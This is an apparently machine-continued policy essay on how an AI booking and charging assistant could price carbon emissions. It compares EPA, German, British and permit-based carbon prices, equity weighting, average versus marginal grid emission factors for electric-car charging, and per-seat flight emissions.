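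A regret rule is less extreme. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best option would have, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With EPA's range of $120 to $340, the largest regret is $11 for the flight and $22 for the train, so the assistant would book the flight. With the range of $32 to $874, the largest regret is $91 for the flight and $35 for the train, so it would book the train. For two options, the rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range as the carbon price.

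Minimizing the largest possible regret can give strange results with three options. Suppose the user could also make a video call, which is worth $12 less than the train trip and avoids a further 80 kilograms of emissions. With EPA's range, the largest possible regret becomes $26 for the flight, $22 for the train and $24 for the call. Adding the call makes the assistant book the train instead of the flight, even though it doesn't recommend the call itself.

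A target-consistent price, such as the British government's £273 a tonne for 2025, reflects the cost of meeting an emissions target. At that price, the extra emissions count for about £41, which is more than $40, so the assistant would book the train. Such a price suits a provider that wants to support a target already adopted by a legislature. Its main weakness is that it measures the cost of cutting emissions instead of the harm they do. If clean technology became cheaper, the price would fall even though each tonne did as much damage as before. EPA accepts such prices for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but not as a measure of damage.

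For ordinary bookings, the expected value is the best default. Even a million of these flights would add only 150,000 tonnes, less than 0.001% of a year's global emissions, so no booking policy on this scale creates a new risk of catastrophe. EPA's method already gives more weight to damage in futures where people are poorer, so an assistant that added a further margin for caution could count the same risk twice.

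### When the range includes the break-even price

The assistant can first look for an option that avoids the dispute. If a faster train has the same emissions as the slower one and is worth only $10 less to the user than the flight, the break-even price falls to $67, and the faster train beats the flight at all of EPA's prices.

If there is no such option, the assistant should treat factual and ethical uncertainty differently. It can average over competing damage models, as EPA does, because they all estimate the same thing. Averaging over discount rates is harder to defend because the compromise may match nobody's values. EPA reports results for its three rates separately. A provider can likewise choose one rate, publish its reason and show what the assistant would recommend under the others.

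For the flight, the assistant could tell the user that the train is better if a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than $267 of damage, and that credible estimates fall on both sides. It shouldn't ask about this at every booking, because few users have a view on the damage from a tonne and a wrong answer often loses little money. If the true figure is anywhere between $120 and $340, choosing the wrong ticket wastes at most $22. The assistant should instead apply the default price automatically and mention the uncertainty only when a lot depends on it, such as when a company is about to book the same trip for 500 employees.

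## Germany's two carbon prices and America's missing one: whose figure a global assistant should use

Governments disagree on the price of carbon, so a provider that wants to use an official figure still has to choose between them. For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026, Germany's environment agency recommends either €350 or €1,000. The American federal government no longer has a figure. An assistant with users in both countries needs a rule for which price to apply to each booking.

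### Two figures for one tonne

The German Environment Agency, or Umweltbundesamt, publishes prices for pollution that officials and businesses can use in their calculations. Its handbook of environmental costs, *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), recommends a carbon price of €1,000 a tonne if the welfare of present and future people counts equally, and €350 with a pure time preference of 1% a year. At 1%, a welfare loss counts for 74% of its full value if it happens in 30 years and 55% if it happens in 60. Both prices are in 2025 euros and rise to €1,240 and €485 for a tonne emitted in 2050.

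Eser and colleagues don't say which of Germany's two carbon prices is right, but they advise anyone who uses one to repeat the calculation with the other. Suppose a flight emits 100 kilograms more than a train, so the charge is either €35 or €100. If the user values the flight at less than €35 more than the train, the assistant would book the train under both prices. If the user values it at over €100 more, the assistant would book the flight under both. Between those amounts, the booking depends on how much weight future people's welfare gets, and a provider that builds in only one price decides that for its users.

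For a whole country, the choice between the two carbon prices changes the damage estimate by hundreds of billions of euros. The German Environment Agency's *Climate action pays off* puts the worldwide damage from Germany's 2024 emissions at €647 billion if all generations count equally. With a 1% rate of time preference, the estimate would be roughly €225 billion.

Both prices come from a modified version of GIVE, the country-by-country model of the three EPA averaged to get its $190. Eser and colleagues consider them very conservative because GIVE leaves out many kinds of damage. Umweltbundesamt's English summary, *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, suggests that including them would probably raise the estimates at least tenfold. It gives no calculation for this, so a provider shouldn't multiply the German figures by ten on that basis.

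Burning fuel at high altitude does extra harm, so for flights without better data the agency suggests multiplying emissions by three. That would raise the charges for the flight's own carbon dioxide to €105 or €300 per 100 kilograms. Methane, which matters for food orders, needs its own price. For 2025, Eser and colleagues give €9.22 a kilogram with no time preference and €5.80 with a 1% rate. The gap is narrower than for carbon dioxide because methane does most of its damage soon after it is emitted. Many databases instead convert a kilogram of methane from livestock into 27 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At the 2025 carbon price of €990 a tonne, that comes to about €27, nearly three times the direct estimate of €9.22.

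### Why Washington dropped its figure

The American figure has changed with almost every administration. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that it was $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. On May 5, 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate. Clark (2025) also told agencies to consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and not to convert them into dollars even when court rulings oblige an agency to count emissions.

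Clark's main reason is uncertainty. He lists eight things that nobody knows well enough, including how much human emissions are changing the climate, how those changes affect the economy, how fast population and incomes will grow, what technology will do and which discount rate is right. He argues that comparing such uncertain dollar figures with costs that officials can measure much better misleads the public and leads to bad decisions.

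This objection is partly fair, because $190 a tonne is less certain than a fuel bill, even though the two look equally solid in a spreadsheet. But uncertainty about a harm is not evidence that the harm is small. Someone who thought $190 and zero equally likely would still have an expected price of $95. EPA's method already allows for several of the uncertainties Clark lists.

The doubt about whether emissions are changing the climate would justify a much lower carbon price if the evidence supported that doubt, but the administration later avoided relying on it. In February 2026, the EPA revoked its "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which had obliged it to regulate them. According to Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, the agency did not dispute the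 science in its final rule and relied mainly on legal arguments.

EPA also argues that regulating vehicle emissions is futile, because even eliminating every greenhouse gas emission from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error. The same reasoning would excuse other diffuse harms, such as a driver delaying 600 others by one second each, even though those delays total ten minutes.

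Critics of the memorandum reply that having no figure amounts to using zero. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, and that a government can assume climate change does no harm, but that doesn't make it true. The criticism fully applies to an assistant that ranks options by a score, because a harm missing from the formula cannot affect the ranking. It is slightly too strong for a ministry, where an official can consider emissions without pricing them. The provider could show users the kilograms of emissions and let them decide, but that suits an occasional large purchase better than the hundreds of small choices an assistant makes on its own.

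Clark also argues that, unless the law requires more, agencies should consider only effects inside the United States, to "prioritize the interests of the American people". A defender could add that Americans bear the cost of American regulations, so their government should not impose those costs to benefit foreigners. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) note that ignoring harm outside the United States can change the price by a factor of ten. At a tenth of $190, the charge for 100 kilograms would fall from $19 to $1.90.

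If every country followed this rule, most climate damage would go uncounted, including the damage that Chinese and Indian emissions do to Americans. Americans could therefore lose from the rule even by its own standard. The rule also suits an assistant less well than a government. The assistant's score already reflects loyalty to its user by counting the user's benefit. A domestic price would protect Americans and leave out foreigners, but both groups are mostly strangers to the user, and a provider with customers in a hundred countries has no mandate to favour either.

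### What 100 kilograms costs

Britain's figure of £273 a tonne for 2025 reflects the cost of meeting its climate targets. Eser and colleagues reject that approach for measuring damage because a government with a weaker target would get a lower price, even though each tonne does the same harm.

Permit prices are lower again. EU permits cost roughly €75 a tonne in 2025, and permits in Britain's separate market cost roughly £50. Companies actually pay these prices. Silva (2026) reports in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* that EU auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, 11% more than the year before. But a permit price depends on how many permits governments issue and how much companies want to emit. The Regulatory Policy Committee stresses that Britain's carbon value is separate from the permit price and is meant to reflect the full cost across the economy.

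The table converts these figures at assumed rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

| Figure | Per tonne | 100 kg | 100 kg in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, no time preference (2026) | €1,000 | €100 | $115 |
| Germany, 1% time preference (2026) | €350 | €35 | $40 |
| British carbon value (2025) | £273 | £27.30 | $35 |
| EPA's central estimate (for 2020) | $190 | $19 | $19 |
| EU permit (2025) | about €75 | €7.50 | $9 |
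| British permit (2025) | about £50 | £5 | $7 |
| US federal government (since May 2025) | none | none | $0 |

The British value is in 2022 pounds and would roughly match the lower German figure after adjusting for inflation. That match would be a coincidence, because the two measure different things. EPA's figure is in 2020 dollars and would also be somewhat higher today, but still well below both German figures, even though all three are damage estimates based partly on GIVE. Much of that gap comes from how the Germans count losses to poorer people.

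### How equity weights raise the price

When a storm destroys a house in a poor country, the loss in money is usually smaller than in a rich one, because the house was cheaper. The family's loss of welfare is at least as large, and often larger because they have no insurance. Adding up the money therefore understates the harm. An equity weight corrects for this by multiplying each loss:

weight = (reference consumption / victim's consumption)^η

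The reference is the consumption of whichever group gets a weight of 1, and the power η is the same as in the discounting rule. For someone with a tenth of the reference consumption, the weight is 10 if η is 1 and about 32 if η is 1.5. Eser and colleagues illustrate the method with a power of 1 and average incomes. One euro of damage is 1/500 of annual income where people earn €500 a year and 1/5,000 where they earn €5,000, so it counts ten times as much in the poorer country.

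The choice of reference greatly changes the result. Suppose a tonne does $20 of damage in a rich region and $80 in a region where consumption per person is a tenth as high.

| η | Price with the rich region as reference | Price with the poor region as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $820 | $82 |
| 1.5 | $2,550 | $81 |

If the poor region is the reference, weighting lowers the price, because losses in the rich region count for less than their money value. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* that the choice of reference region can change real estimates by two orders of magnitude. The German agency uses German income as its reference, so its prices value the damage as if everyone in the world were as rich as the average German. The agency ignores differences in income within Germany.

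Prest and colleagues made the same calculation from an American point of view. In November 2023, new federal guidelines allowed agencies to use equity weights, with the median American income as the reference and a suggested η of 1.4. At that η, a country with a third of American income gets a weight of nearly 5. The median American earns more than about 90% of the world's population, so almost all climate damage gets a weight above 1. The weights multiply GIVE's carbon price by nearly eight. The weighted price is more than $1,300 a tonne with a time preference of 0.1%, and about $400 with 1.5%.

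These figures are sensitive to η. Weighting multiplies the price by roughly four to ten when η is between 1 and 1.5, and by more than 25 when η is 2. Raising η also makes losses to future people count for less if they will be richer, which lowers the price. As η rises from zero, the weighted price therefore falls at first and later climbs steeply. Weighting rich and poor people differently within each country would probably raise it further.

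Accepting the weights would settle the booking that EPA's estimates left undecided. The flight's break-even price was $267 a tonne, so every figure in Prest and colleagues' range of $400 to $1,300 favours the train if the user has a typical American income. The choice no longer depends on the dispute about time preference, which had a large effect on the unweighted prices.

However, a high power has the odd effect of counting a death in a poor country more than one in a rich country. EPA's method counts an American death ten times as much as one in a country with a tenth of American income. A power of 1 gives the poorer country a weight of 10, which makes the two deaths equal and is a strong argument for weighting. A power of 1.4 gives it a weight of 25, so a death there counts two and a half times as much as an American one. People who support weighting because they think all lives count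 equally have a reason to use a power close to 1, at least for deaths.

### The user's benefit needs a weight too

An assistant that multiplies a poor farmer's losses by ten but leaves a poor user's gains unweighted treats people unequally. The 2023 guidelines ruled this out for agencies, which had to weight all costs and benefits if they weighted any. Prest and colleagues compare the choice of reference income to a choice of units, because it changes the numbers but not the outcome as long as costs and benefits use the same reference income.

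Suppose the power is 1, and a flight emits 100 kilograms more than a train and is worth $30 more to a user in the rich region. With the rich region as the reference, the extra harm is $82 and the extra benefit is $30, so the train is the better choice. With the poor region as the reference, both figures fall by a factor of ten, to $8.20 and $3, so the train is still better. An assistant that compared the $8.20 with the unweighted $30 would wrongly book the flight.

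Now suppose the user lives in the poor region and also gains $30. With the rich region as the reference, the harm is still $82, but the benefit counts as $300, so the flight wins. The assistant can reach the same answer without weighting the benefit, by charging a price that uses this user's own consumption as the reference. The charge is then $8.20, which is less than $30. In general,

user's price = reference price × (user's consumption / reference consumption)^η

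With a power of 1, Germany's €350 a tonne becomes €35 for a user with a tenth of German consumption. A provider that charged this user €350 and left their benefit unweighted would overweight the harm tenfold. Eser and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, saying that anyone using their figures outside Germany should adapt them to local incomes.

Scaling the price this way lets a poorer user cause more harm for the same gain in dollars. This is the reverse of the problem with willingness to pay, which lets a richer user cause more harm for the same saving of time. The scaling is fair if $30 does ten times as much good for the poorer user as for the richer one. With Prest and colleagues' weights, a user with about a quarter of the median American income would face a price close to EPA's unweighted $190, and the price would rise with income.

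The difficulty is knowing who is poor. An assistant that uses national averages applies a low carbon price to a millionaire in Nairobi and a high one to a cleaner in Munich. Guessing each user's income would reduce such errors, but it would be intrusive and sometimes wrong.

### Would cash do more good?

Many economists object to equity weights because cash transfers can help poor people at a lower cost. Suppose it would cost a rich user $300 to avoid emitting a tonne that does $100 of damage to people with a tenth of the user's income. With a weight of 10, the damage counts as $1,000, so the assistant avoids the emissions. But the user could instead emit the tonne and pay the victims $200. The victims would gain $100 after the damage, and the user would save $100 compared with avoiding the emissions. On this view, the price should measure damage without weights, and governments should deal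 with poverty through taxes and aid.

But the payment doesn't happen. Eser and colleagues agree that weighting would be unnecessary if polluters promptly compensated their victims, but consider this unrealistic between distant regions or between generations. Prest and colleagues also call such compensation rare. An assistant with an internal price transfers no money, so the user who takes the flight keeps the whole gain while the victims bear the whole loss. A provider that did pay the victims, or funded a charity that reached them, would have a good case for dropping the weights. Otherwise, the argument against weighting relies on an alternative that isn't available.

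Opponents can also point out that few people apply such weights in the rest of their lives. Someone who thought a dollar was worth ten times as much to a poor stranger would give away far more money than almost anybody does. But people commonly distinguish between failing to help a stranger and damaging the stranger's crops. A person can reject a duty to give away most of their income and still think that the size of any harm they cause depends on how badly it hurts the victim.

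### Four rules for a worldwide assistant

Suppose a German, a Briton and an American on similar incomes travel abroad, as does a fourth traveller with a tenth of their income, whose government publishes no carbon price. Each can take a flight that is worth $30 more to them than the train and emits 100 kilograms more. No tax or permit covers the emissions. The table shows the charge under several rules, using the lower German figure and a power of 1 for the income-scaled price.

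| Rule | German | Briton | American | Fourth traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's country | $40 | $35 | $0 | $0 |
| Provider's country, if American | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One global figure of $190 a tonne | $19 | $19 | $19 | $19 |
| One global figure scaled to income | $40 | $40 | $40 | $4 |

**The user's country.** If the assistant uses the carbon price of each user's country, it books the train for German and British users and the flight for Americans, although a seat on that plane does the same harm whoever sits in it. The rule has democratic appeal because each user gets a price from a government they can help vote out. But these governments chose their figures for other purposes. Clark's memorandum applies to federal agencies and does not require private companies to treat emissions as harmless. Germany's two figures are an agency's recommendations, and the assistant would still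 have to choose between them.

Climate policy may also vary within a country. Tandon and colleagues cite an analysis showing that 19 American states, with nearly half the country's population, remain committed to net-zero targets. Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language about the social cost of carbon.

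Under this rule, political reversals directly change the charge. For an American user, the charge for 100 kilograms would have fallen from $4.20 to less than 50 cents, risen to $19, and then dropped to zero, all in about a decade. Some of the rise reflected better models and a lower discount rate, but the drop to zero did not come from a new estimate of the damage.

An assistant could use the carbon price of its provider's country. This rule treats all users alike and is simple to administer, but it is the hardest option to justify to them, since a user in Jakarta has no say in American elections. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American companies, so their users everywhere would currently get a price of zero, and one election could change it for all of them. A provider could also change the price by moving its headquarters.

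For traffic, noise and local air pollution, the natural choice is to use official figures from the place where the harm occurs, because the people harmed live under the city or national government that sets them. Users also can't evade these figures by changing the country on their account. The figures do need equity weights, because official values for health damage usually rise with income, and an assistant that used them unweighted would tend to route a lorry through the poorer of two towns. Carbon dioxide causes harm worldwide, and most countries have no official figure for their own share of the damage. The assistant would therefore need a global estimate, and the provider would still have to decide how to add up losses in rich and poor countries.

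A single global figure, based on an estimate of worldwide damage, treats equal harms equally and doesn't change when a government does. In its simplest form, everybody faces $190 a tonne, and all four travellers take the flight. This is consistent if the assistant weights neither harms nor benefits by income, but it counts a poor family's losses only at their money value. The income-scaled version corrects that. It puts the three richer travellers on the train and the fourth on the plane, a difference based on income rather than on which party won an election.

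A global figure is weak on legitimacy because no world government has approved one. The provider would be choosing among Germany's figures, EPA's and many others on behalf of people who never agreed to any of them. The provider can limit its discretion by adopting a published model and stating which time preference and η it used. Users who prefer their own country's official figure could select it.

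Evasion is less of a problem than it would be for a tax, because nobody pays an internal price. A user who wants the flight can ask for it and has little reason to lie about where they live. Companies have more scope for evasion. Under the user's-country rule, a firm with offices in Berlin and Houston could arrange all its travel through Houston and still report that its assistant prices carbon. Under the income-scaled price, a firm could book through its office in the poorest country. The provider can prevent this by basing the price for business travel on the income of the country where the firm earns most of its revenue.

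For carbon dioxide, the best of these rules is the income-scaled global figure, applied using broad bands of national income rather than guesses about individuals. Richer users will lose some convenience. At Germany's lower figure, they would give up a flight for a train that emits 100 kilograms less unless the flight was worth at least $40 more to them, and some of them may switch to an assistant with no carbon price. A provider that can't accept this could start with the unweighted $190, which is much closer to the damage estimates than zero.

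Permit prices would make a poor substitute for a damage estimate, partly because governments continually bargain over them. In November 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reported a provisional agreement to give energy-intensive industries roughly 121 million free permits as a "safety cushion". The same month, eight EU countries opposed further delays to the bloc's expanded carbon market, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). A provider that copied the permit price into its objective would also copy the results of these disputes, which don't affect how much damage each tonne emitted does.

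The provider must also decide how often to update its figure. The UK government reviews its carbon values every five years, so that it can use new evidence without changing the values so often that officials judge similar policies by different standards. It allows an earlier review if the evidence or the policy regime changes enough. A provider could copy this schedule but allow early reviews only for new evidence, so that an election alone never changed the figure.

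National policy still matters because the assistant deducts existing public carbon prices to avoid double counting. Under British guidance, officials apply the carbon value to emissions at home and abroad, and adjust for any carbon price that market prices already include. The assistant should deduct the tax or permit price that covers the fuel, wherever the user comes from. On a flight from Paris to Rome, the German and the American both pay for the same EU permits through their fares, so the assistant should make the same adjustment for both.

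## Charging an electric car: average or marginal emissions

An assistant has to multiply its provider's price per tonne of carbon dioxide by the number of tonnes emitted. For petrol, that number follows from the chemistry of the fuel. Electricity is harder because all the power stations on a grid feed the same wires, so nobody can trace the electricity in a car's battery to a particular station.

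Suppose an assistant decides when to charge an electric car that needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough for about 60 kilometres. The grid gets 60% of its electricity from wind and sun and 40% from gas plants, which emit 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh.

### Three emission factors

An emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. Gagnon and Cole (2022) compare three of them in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*.

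The average factor is the grid's total emissions divided by its total consumption. If gas plants supply 40% of the electricity and emit 400 kilograms per MWh, and the other sources emit nothing, the average is 160 kilograms per MWh. The short-run marginal factor is the extra emissions from one more unit of demand if the power stations and lines stay as they are. It is 400 if a gas plant raises its output for the car, and zero if operators would otherwise switch off wind turbines for lack of demand. The long-run marginal factor also includes the effect of power stations that companies build or close in response to changes in demand. If companies met 70% of lasting new demand with new wind and solar farms and the rest with gas, the long-run factor would be 120.

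| Factor | Emissions from 10 kWh | Charge at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.6 kg | $0.30 |
| Short-run marginal, gas responds | 4 kg | $0.76 |
| Short-run marginal, spare wind | 0 kg | $0 |
| Long-run marginal | 1.2 kg | $0.23 |

The choice of emissions factor can matter as much as the dispute over the price. The average factor at $190 a tonne gives the same charge as the gas plant's factor at $76 a tonne.

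An internal price should reflect the extra harm an action causes, so a marginal factor is the natural choice. If power-sector emissions were capped, that factor would need the same adjustment as for flights. The average factor divides up emissions that would mostly have happened anyway, but everybody's shares add up to the grid's total. If every consumer on this grid used the gas plants' factor, their reported emissions would total 2.5 times what the grid produced.

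### When the average signal picks the wrong hour

If the average emissions factor is lower than the marginal factor by the same amount in every hour, it makes electricity look too clean but doesn't change the best time to charge. The timing goes wrong when the two factors rank the hours differently.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the grid gets 80% of its power from nuclear and wind and 20% from coal, which emits 900 kilograms per MWh, and a coal plant meets any extra demand. At noon it gets 40% from clean sources and 60% from gas, which emits 400 kilograms per MWh, and a gas plant meets any extra demand. Average emissions are 180 kilograms per MWh at night and 240 at noon, so an assistant that uses the average charges the car at night and counts a saving of 0.6 kilograms on a 10 kWh charge. But charging at night causes 9 kilograms of emissions, compared with 4 at noon. At $190 a tonne, the assistant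 records a benefit of 11 cents when it has caused 95 cents of extra harm.

*Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (Bhandarkar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which moving charging to night hours with low average emissions could raise short-run marginal emissions in some American regions, because coal plants often meet the added demand at night. *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging* (2025) cites a similar result from Huber and colleagues.

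Data centres also have to choose between average and marginal emissions when they decide where and when to run flexible computing jobs. *One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) summarises a simulation by Gorka and colleagues that shifted data-centre demand on a test grid in response to different emissions signals. Only the marginal signal reduced the grid's emissions. Average-based signals left them almost unchanged or slightly higher, but made the data centres look cleaner by shifting about 1% of the accounted emissions onto other consumers. The simulation used one artificial grid, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

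Shi and Yan also modelled the fossil-fuel plants of PJM, the largest American grid operator, for every hour of 2025. In January the average factor was 350 kilograms per MWh, but an extra 100 megawatts (MW) of demand caused emissions of 650 kilograms per MWh. The car's charge would be $0.67 at the average factor and $1.24 at the marginal one. The true gap is probably smaller. Their model leaves out congestion on power lines, and it has coal plants responding in 45–49% of hours, while PJM's data show coal responding in only 21–28% of five-minute intervals.

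### Can anyone check a marginal signal?

Suppliers have to estimate marginal factors with models of how the grid has behaved, because meters can't record what each power station would have produced if one car had stayed unplugged.

Suppliers disagree about whether this is good enough. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, report that Electricity Maps, a leading seller of carbon data, stopped supporting marginal signals because nobody could verify them. WattTime, which sells marginal signals and advocates their use, acknowledges that "marginal emissions are not directly measurable" and that it is hard to tell which model is best without a true value for comparison. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), a study of delaying computing jobs to cleaner hours, used average factors because the marginal data were too uncertain, and noted that Google's scheduling system did the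 same.

Marginal factors are also hard to predict. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days a week apart in January 2023. The average factor followed a similar pattern on both days, while the marginal factor varied significantly. PJM publishes a marginal rate every five minutes, and Shi and Yan sorted these rates into four groups, such as those typical of gas or coal. At a site in Virginia in January 2025, the next rate fell in the same group only 49% of the time, compared with 41% by chance. Charging 10 kWh on a typical 7-kilowatt home charger takes almost an hour and a half, so the rate when the car is plugged in is a poor guide to the emissions from the whole charge.

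If the extra demand on a grid is nearly always met by gas and coal, even a crude marginal factor estimates the harm from using more electricity better than a precisely measured average does. Choosing between two hours is harder, because the assistant needs the difference between two uncertain numbers. It should delay charging only when that difference is large, as it is when operators are about to waste wind or solar power.

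Wiesner and Kao want grid operators to report this wasted power directly. California's operator already publishes hourly figures. They argue that such a measure would also include surplus power from coal plants that are slow to reduce their output, which would count as dirty under a marginal signal. But if a coal plant will burn the same amount of fuel whether or not the car charges, its true marginal factor is zero. Their example is therefore an objection to how suppliers calculate the signal, not to the concept of marginal emissions.

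A large provider could test a signal itself by varying its cars' charging times at random and comparing the recorded emissions of power stations, much as Google switched its routing algorithm on and off by day. It would need many cars and many days to detect an effect, because the output of PJM's fossil-fuel plants typically changed by about 1.6 gigawatts from one hour to the next in January 2025.

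### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's unfinished revision

A provider might hope to borrow an official rule from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards thousands of companies use to report their emissions. Its 2015 Scope 2 rules, which cover purchased electricity, require companies to report one figure based on the local grid's average emissions factor and, where the information exists, another based on their electricity contracts.

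These rules can penalise a company for cutting emissions. If the company in the two-hour example moved its charging from 2 a.m. to noon, it would cut actual emissions by 5 kilograms per car, but with hourly average factors it would report an increase of 0.6 kilograms.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes proposals to make the Scope 2 figures more precise, including a requirement that large companies match their clean-energy contracts to their consumption hour by hour. The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses, which showed low support for hourly matching. In July 2026, the organisation's standards board asked for further work on several alternatives. Even the original proposals would have kept the average factor for the location-based figure.

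A parallel consultation on marginal factors proposed measuring the effect of clean-energy purchases by multiplying the electricity bought in each hour by that hour's marginal emissions rate. According to GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), 84 of the 133 respondents who answered thought this formula inappropriate. Many objected to the burden of collecting hourly data. Others thought the formula one-sided, because it credited companies for the emissions that clean-energy projects avoid and ignored the emissions that their consumption causes. An assistant that charges cars mainly needs to measure the emissions caused by consumption.

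GHG Protocol has since proposed that companies publish the impact of their actions in a separate statement, alongside their ordinary emissions and contracts. It plans to consult on a combined standard with the International Organization for Standardization in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish it in the last quarter of 2028. Until then, a provider has to choose its own method.

### Moving a million cars at once

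Suppose wind farms are wasting 500 MW of power. Charging one car now causes no emissions. But if a provider sees an emissions factor of zero and starts charging a million cars at 7 kW each, it adds 7,000 MW of demand. The spare wind covers the first 71,000 cars, and gas plants supply the other 6,500 MW, emitting 2,600 tonnes an hour. Averaged over all the cars, that is 3.7 kg per 10 kWh, almost as much as if there had been no spare wind.

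The mistake resembles sending every driver to the empty bridge. The factor for one car applies only while the same power station keeps responding. For a block of cars that adds Δ MW to an existing demand of θ, the provider needs

factor = [*E*(θ + Δ) − *E*(θ)] / Δ

where *E* is the grid's hourly emissions at a given demand. In one hour that Shi and Yan examined, the responding coal plant emitted 960 kilograms per MWh but had only 47.5 MW to spare, enough for about 6,800 cars. A gas plant emitting 400 came next. For a 100 MW increase, the correct factor was about 660, so the one-car factor was 45% too high. If the cleaner plant had come first, the one-car factor would have been too low.

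Such errors become common as the block grows. For an increase of 50 MW, or about 7,000 cars, the one-car factor was wrong by more than 10% in 7–12% of hours, depending on the month. For 1 GW, or about 143,000 cars, the share was 60–83% in every month except July, when it was 42%.

The provider should therefore compare the total emissions of whole schedules. In the wind example, a good schedule would charge about 71,000 cars in the windy hour and spread the rest over other hours. To make this comparison, the provider needs either a model of the grid or emissions factors from the grid operator for several sizes of increase in demand. Shi and Yan recommend that operators publish these factors.

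### Demand that lasts for years

A provider that charges millions of cars every night also affects which power plants companies build. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, a reply to Holland and colleagues, who had recommended short-run marginal rates for judging policies. Many American states require a minimum share of clean electricity, so utilities there have to add clean supply when demand grows.

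Gagnon and Cole tested how well each factor predicted the extra emissions from new demand. They simulated the American grid over a 20-year period with and without 31 patterns of new demand, some mostly by day and some mostly by night. The typical error was 131 kilograms per MWh for the long-run factor, 201 for the average factor and 476 for the short-run factor. The short-run factor overestimated emissions in every case because using it means assuming that existing gas and coal plants would serve the new demand indefinitely.

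The average did better than the short-run factor partly by luck. It wrongly counted existing nuclear and hydroelectric power as supplying new demand, but it also left out new wind and solar farms, and the two errors roughly cancelled. It also made charging at night look cleaner, although daytime demand generally caused lower emissions by encouraging companies to build solar farms. The test somewhat favoured the long-run factor, since Gagnon and Cole calculated it with the same model they used as the benchmark. The test shows that the factor summarises the model well, but the real grid may develop differently.

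Bhandarkar and colleagues applied a different model to electric cars in the western United States. They started with 15.6 million electric cars and added 780,000. The table shows the emissions from a 10 kWh charge, calculated from their results.

| Factor | Kilograms per MWh | Emissions from 10 kWh | Charge at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 130 | 1.3 kg | $0.25 |
| Short-run marginal | 510 | 5.1 kg | $0.97 |
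| Long-run marginal | 170 | 1.7 kg | $0.32 |

The long-run factor varied widely by place. It was 320 in northern Nevada but −120 in Colorado, where, in the model, the extra cars led to enough new wind and solar power to displace some coal and gas. These results assume the policies and technology costs of the time, and the factor would probably rise if governments withdrew support for renewable energy.

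When drivers could shift charging by up to 12 hours in either direction to minimise costs, more of them charged in the middle of the day, and the model then added enough solar power to bring the long-run factor close to zero. Bhandarkar and colleagues also found that charging by the short-run marginal signal could cause more emissions than following electricity prices. The short-run signal can therefore be the wrong standing rule for a whole fleet, even when it is right for one car on a given night.

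For a large provider, the best default is a schedule based on long-run factors for each hour of the day, which Gagnon and Cole's laboratory publishes for most of the United States. The provider can then use short-run information to adjust the schedule on unusual days, such as when a storm produces more wind power than the grid can use. A small provider with too few cars to influence investment could reasonably rely more on short-run factors, but it should still account for other providers that may be following the same signal.

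### An empty seat on a plane

One passenger adds very little to a flight's emissions in the short run, because the plane usually flies anyway. Suppose a plane carries 150 people and emits 22,500 kilograms of carbon dioxide, an average of 150 kilograms each. The extra fuel burned to carry one more passenger and their luggage might emit 10 kilograms. An assistant that counted only this extra fuel would charge $1.90 for the seat, compared with $28.50 if it used the average.

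But airlines adjust their schedules to demand. Suppose an airline drops one flight for every 150 bookings it loses, and nobody knows how close it is to dropping the next one. A traveller who takes the train has a 1 in 150 chance of being the one who tips the decision. Apart from the fuel for carrying passengers, a cancelled flight saves 21,000 kilograms, so the expected saving is

10 + 21,000 / 150 = 150 kilograms

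This is exactly the average. The traveller's choice saves almost nothing in 149 cases out of 150 and an entire flight in the remaining one. An assistant that ignored this small chance would make a large total error over many bookings.

The result depends on how the airline responds. It may cut the fare and sell the empty seat to somebody who would otherwise have stayed at home. If that happens 40% of the time, the expected saving falls to 90 kilograms and the charge to about $17. An airline may also keep flying a half-empty plane to hold on to a valuable airport slot, which makes a cancellation much less likely. The same reasoning applies to cheap last-minute seats, because tonight's sales can still influence next season's schedule even though tonight's flight is certain to leave.

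A provider with many users faces less uncertainty than a single traveller. If it steers 1,500 people a month, or ten planeloads, from one air route to the train, the airline is likely to reduce its flights. The provider could then estimate the airline's response from published schedules. Until it has that estimate, average emissions per passenger are a reasonable starting point, though probably somewhat too high because airlines refill some of the seats.

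## Groundwater fees and pumping limits: a price per action or a cap on the total

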